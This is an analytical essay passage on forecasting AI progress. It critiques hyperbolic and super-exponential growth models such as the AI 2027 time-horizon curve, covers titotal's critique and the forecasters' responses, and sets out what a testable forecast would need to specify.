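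David Roodman returned to the idea in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of world economic output over about 12,000 years. He added random shocks, so his model gives a range of possible dates for the singularity instead of one, centered around the middle of this century. He did not take the infinity literally, and he showed that the explosion could turn into a collapse if production used up natural resources. World output has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the quarter-century before, but a few slow decades do not refute a model with random shocks. The shocks make the model more realistic than von Foerster's curve but also harder to test.

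A hyperbola is only one way to describe this history. Hanson describes it as a series of exponential modes, each faster than the last. Anders Sandberg's survey *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2013), which Ord recommends, compares many such models, including exponentials, hyperbolas, sums of exponentials and models from growth economics. Sandberg found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion would happen. Much of the evidence for these curves comes from populations, economies and computer chips, so applying it to AI requires a further argument that intelligence grows the same way.

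### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* came with a forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon. The forecasters gave about 45% weight to a super-exponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon started at 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months.

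In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal took this curve apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The doubling times form a fading series, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. After t months the horizon is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This is the power law with p at about 1.15. After two years the horizon is 38 hours, after three it is about five working years, and nine months later it becomes infinite. The starting horizon of 15 minutes does not affect that date. As titotal pointed out, a system that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon at the same time.

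The data were also consistent with other curves. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable constants. The fits were almost equally good, but one curve gave an infinite horizon before 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. Using six curves, each backed by a plausible story, titotal got predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

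In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. They also admitted that a widely shared graph of their forecast had not come from the model and contained a separate error. But they thought they should have given the super-exponential curve more weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at every coding task would not start to fail at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. The horizon could become infinite after a finite amount of training only if it grew super-exponentially at some point.

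titotal had objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person for ever. The forecasters replied that the AI only has to succeed often enough on every task that people can do. On that reading, they were predicting one of Ord's coordinate singularities, and their argument is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually. It does not show that the steepening has begun, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last. The forecasters also expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to keep rising in a straight line as training increased on a logarithmic scale. By their own account, then, the same systems could seem to be accelerating on one measure and progressing steadily on another.

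They also answered the nanosecond objection. If doublings get shorter as the horizon grows, a system with a shorter horizon should start with a longer doubling time. For example, a horizon of just under one second is ten doublings below 15 minutes. Its first doubling would take 4.5/0.9^10, or about 13 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 129 months instead of 45. This removes the absurdity, but the date still depends heavily on two uncertain numbers. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the 45 months would become 90.

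Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, tested the curve by first estimating how hard successive doublings would be and then working out what his estimates implied for the equation. The estimates suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the curve because he could not find a better function that was equally simple.

titotal also found a mistake by running the model backwards. In 2022, it had AI progress going at 0.6 times the baseline speed, as if AI assistance had slowed research down. The program interpolated between a speed-up of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for a superhuman coder, and at the halfway point it took their geometric mean, 3.06. The forecasters had meant to average only the parts above 1, which gives

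1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting this made the median date nine months later. All the corrections together, including another critic's, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The AI Futures Project then replaced the model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The forecasters said that improving the model had changed their views more than the new data had. They still let each doubling of the time horizon take less time than the last, but users could adjust how much less. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that changing this setting alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that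 the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the right value.

### What one number leaves out

The equation dA/dt = f(A) implies that two companies with the same A must progress at the same speed. Suppose research needs both programming and judgement, and its speed is proportional to the lower of the AI's scores for the two. One company's AI scores 100 for programming and 1 for judgement, and another's scores 10 for each. If A is the product of the scores, both companies have an A of 100, but the second progresses ten times as fast, so no function f can be right for both.

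Institutions also affect the speed of progress. A company that tests every new model for three months before its researchers can use it will progress more slowly than one with the same AI that skips the tests.

Newer models partly address this by splitting A up. The AI Futures Project's model separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In this model, further progress in coding matters less and less once a company is short of computing power for experiments, and the fastest takeoffs usually come from improving taste. But the model has 33 parameters, and its designers say they chose many of the values by intuition. titotal listed other influences that the earlier forecast had left out, including the supply of data, regulation, investment and the number of talented people at AI companies. Each new term makes a model more realistic but also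 adds a number that the available data may not be enough to determine.

Kwa instead built a smaller model, with eight parameters. It has no super-exponential horizon, and AI approaches full automation of research without reaching it. In the median simulation, AI still does 99% of AI research by late 2032. Kwa takes this to suggest that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust. However, the two models are not independent, because he based his parameters partly on other forecasters' models. He also thinks his model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

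Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Ord lists several ways to slow self-improvement, including pauses at set levels of capability and limits on how much capability can rise in a month. A limit of 10% a month would turn any faster curve into an exponential that roughly triples A each year. Such a limit is easy to add to the equation, but the equation cannot predict whether a government will impose it. The forecast may even affect that decision, because expecting a runaway gives a government a stronger reason to slow it down. It also gives companies a stronger reason to get there first.

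### Models for a limited range

Von Foerster's curve gives some support to Ord's view that a hyperbola could be a useful model even if it fits only part of the climb. Until 2000 the curve was never wrong by more than about 12%, so it would have been quite useful to someone planning for 1990. It was useless for 2020, and nobody could have told from the fit alone where the useful range would end.

The *AI 2027* forecasters also defend their work on practical grounds. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work, and the forecasters think an explicit model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal would prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agree, but add that such plans must also work if advanced AI arrives soon. People can find an imperfect model useful without accepting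 all of it. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, describes trying out the code with the probability of the super-exponential curve set to about zero.

A model whose date can move by 21 years when one setting changes is better for exploring possibilities than for choosing a year. To make a forecast that evidence could count against, its authors would have to specify several things in advance:

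- the measure, including the tasks, the scale and the date from which they will count growth
- the equation, its constants and the range over which they expect it to hold
- the growth in chips and staff that they assume, and how they will treat a deliberate slowdown
- a rival curve, and the result that would favour it

Even the starting date can change the verdict. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting from the earlier model's release in February, the doubling time is about seven months. Counting from April, when the *AI 2027* forecast began, it is about five. (The forecasters' reply gives four, because it counts a month too few.)

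A forecaster could have set a clear test for the 10% curve by comparing it with the obvious alternative, a plain exponential that also starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months. After one year, the 10% curve predicts a horizon of 1.9 hours and the exponential predicts 1.6 hours, which are too close to tell apart. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, and the curves take about 20 months to differ by that much. After two years, they predict 38 hours and 10 hours, so the forecaster could have promised to drop the 10% curve if the measured horizon was below 20 hours. A result near 38 hours would have supported the curve for the first seven doublings, but it wouldn't have shown whether later doublings would keep getting shorter.
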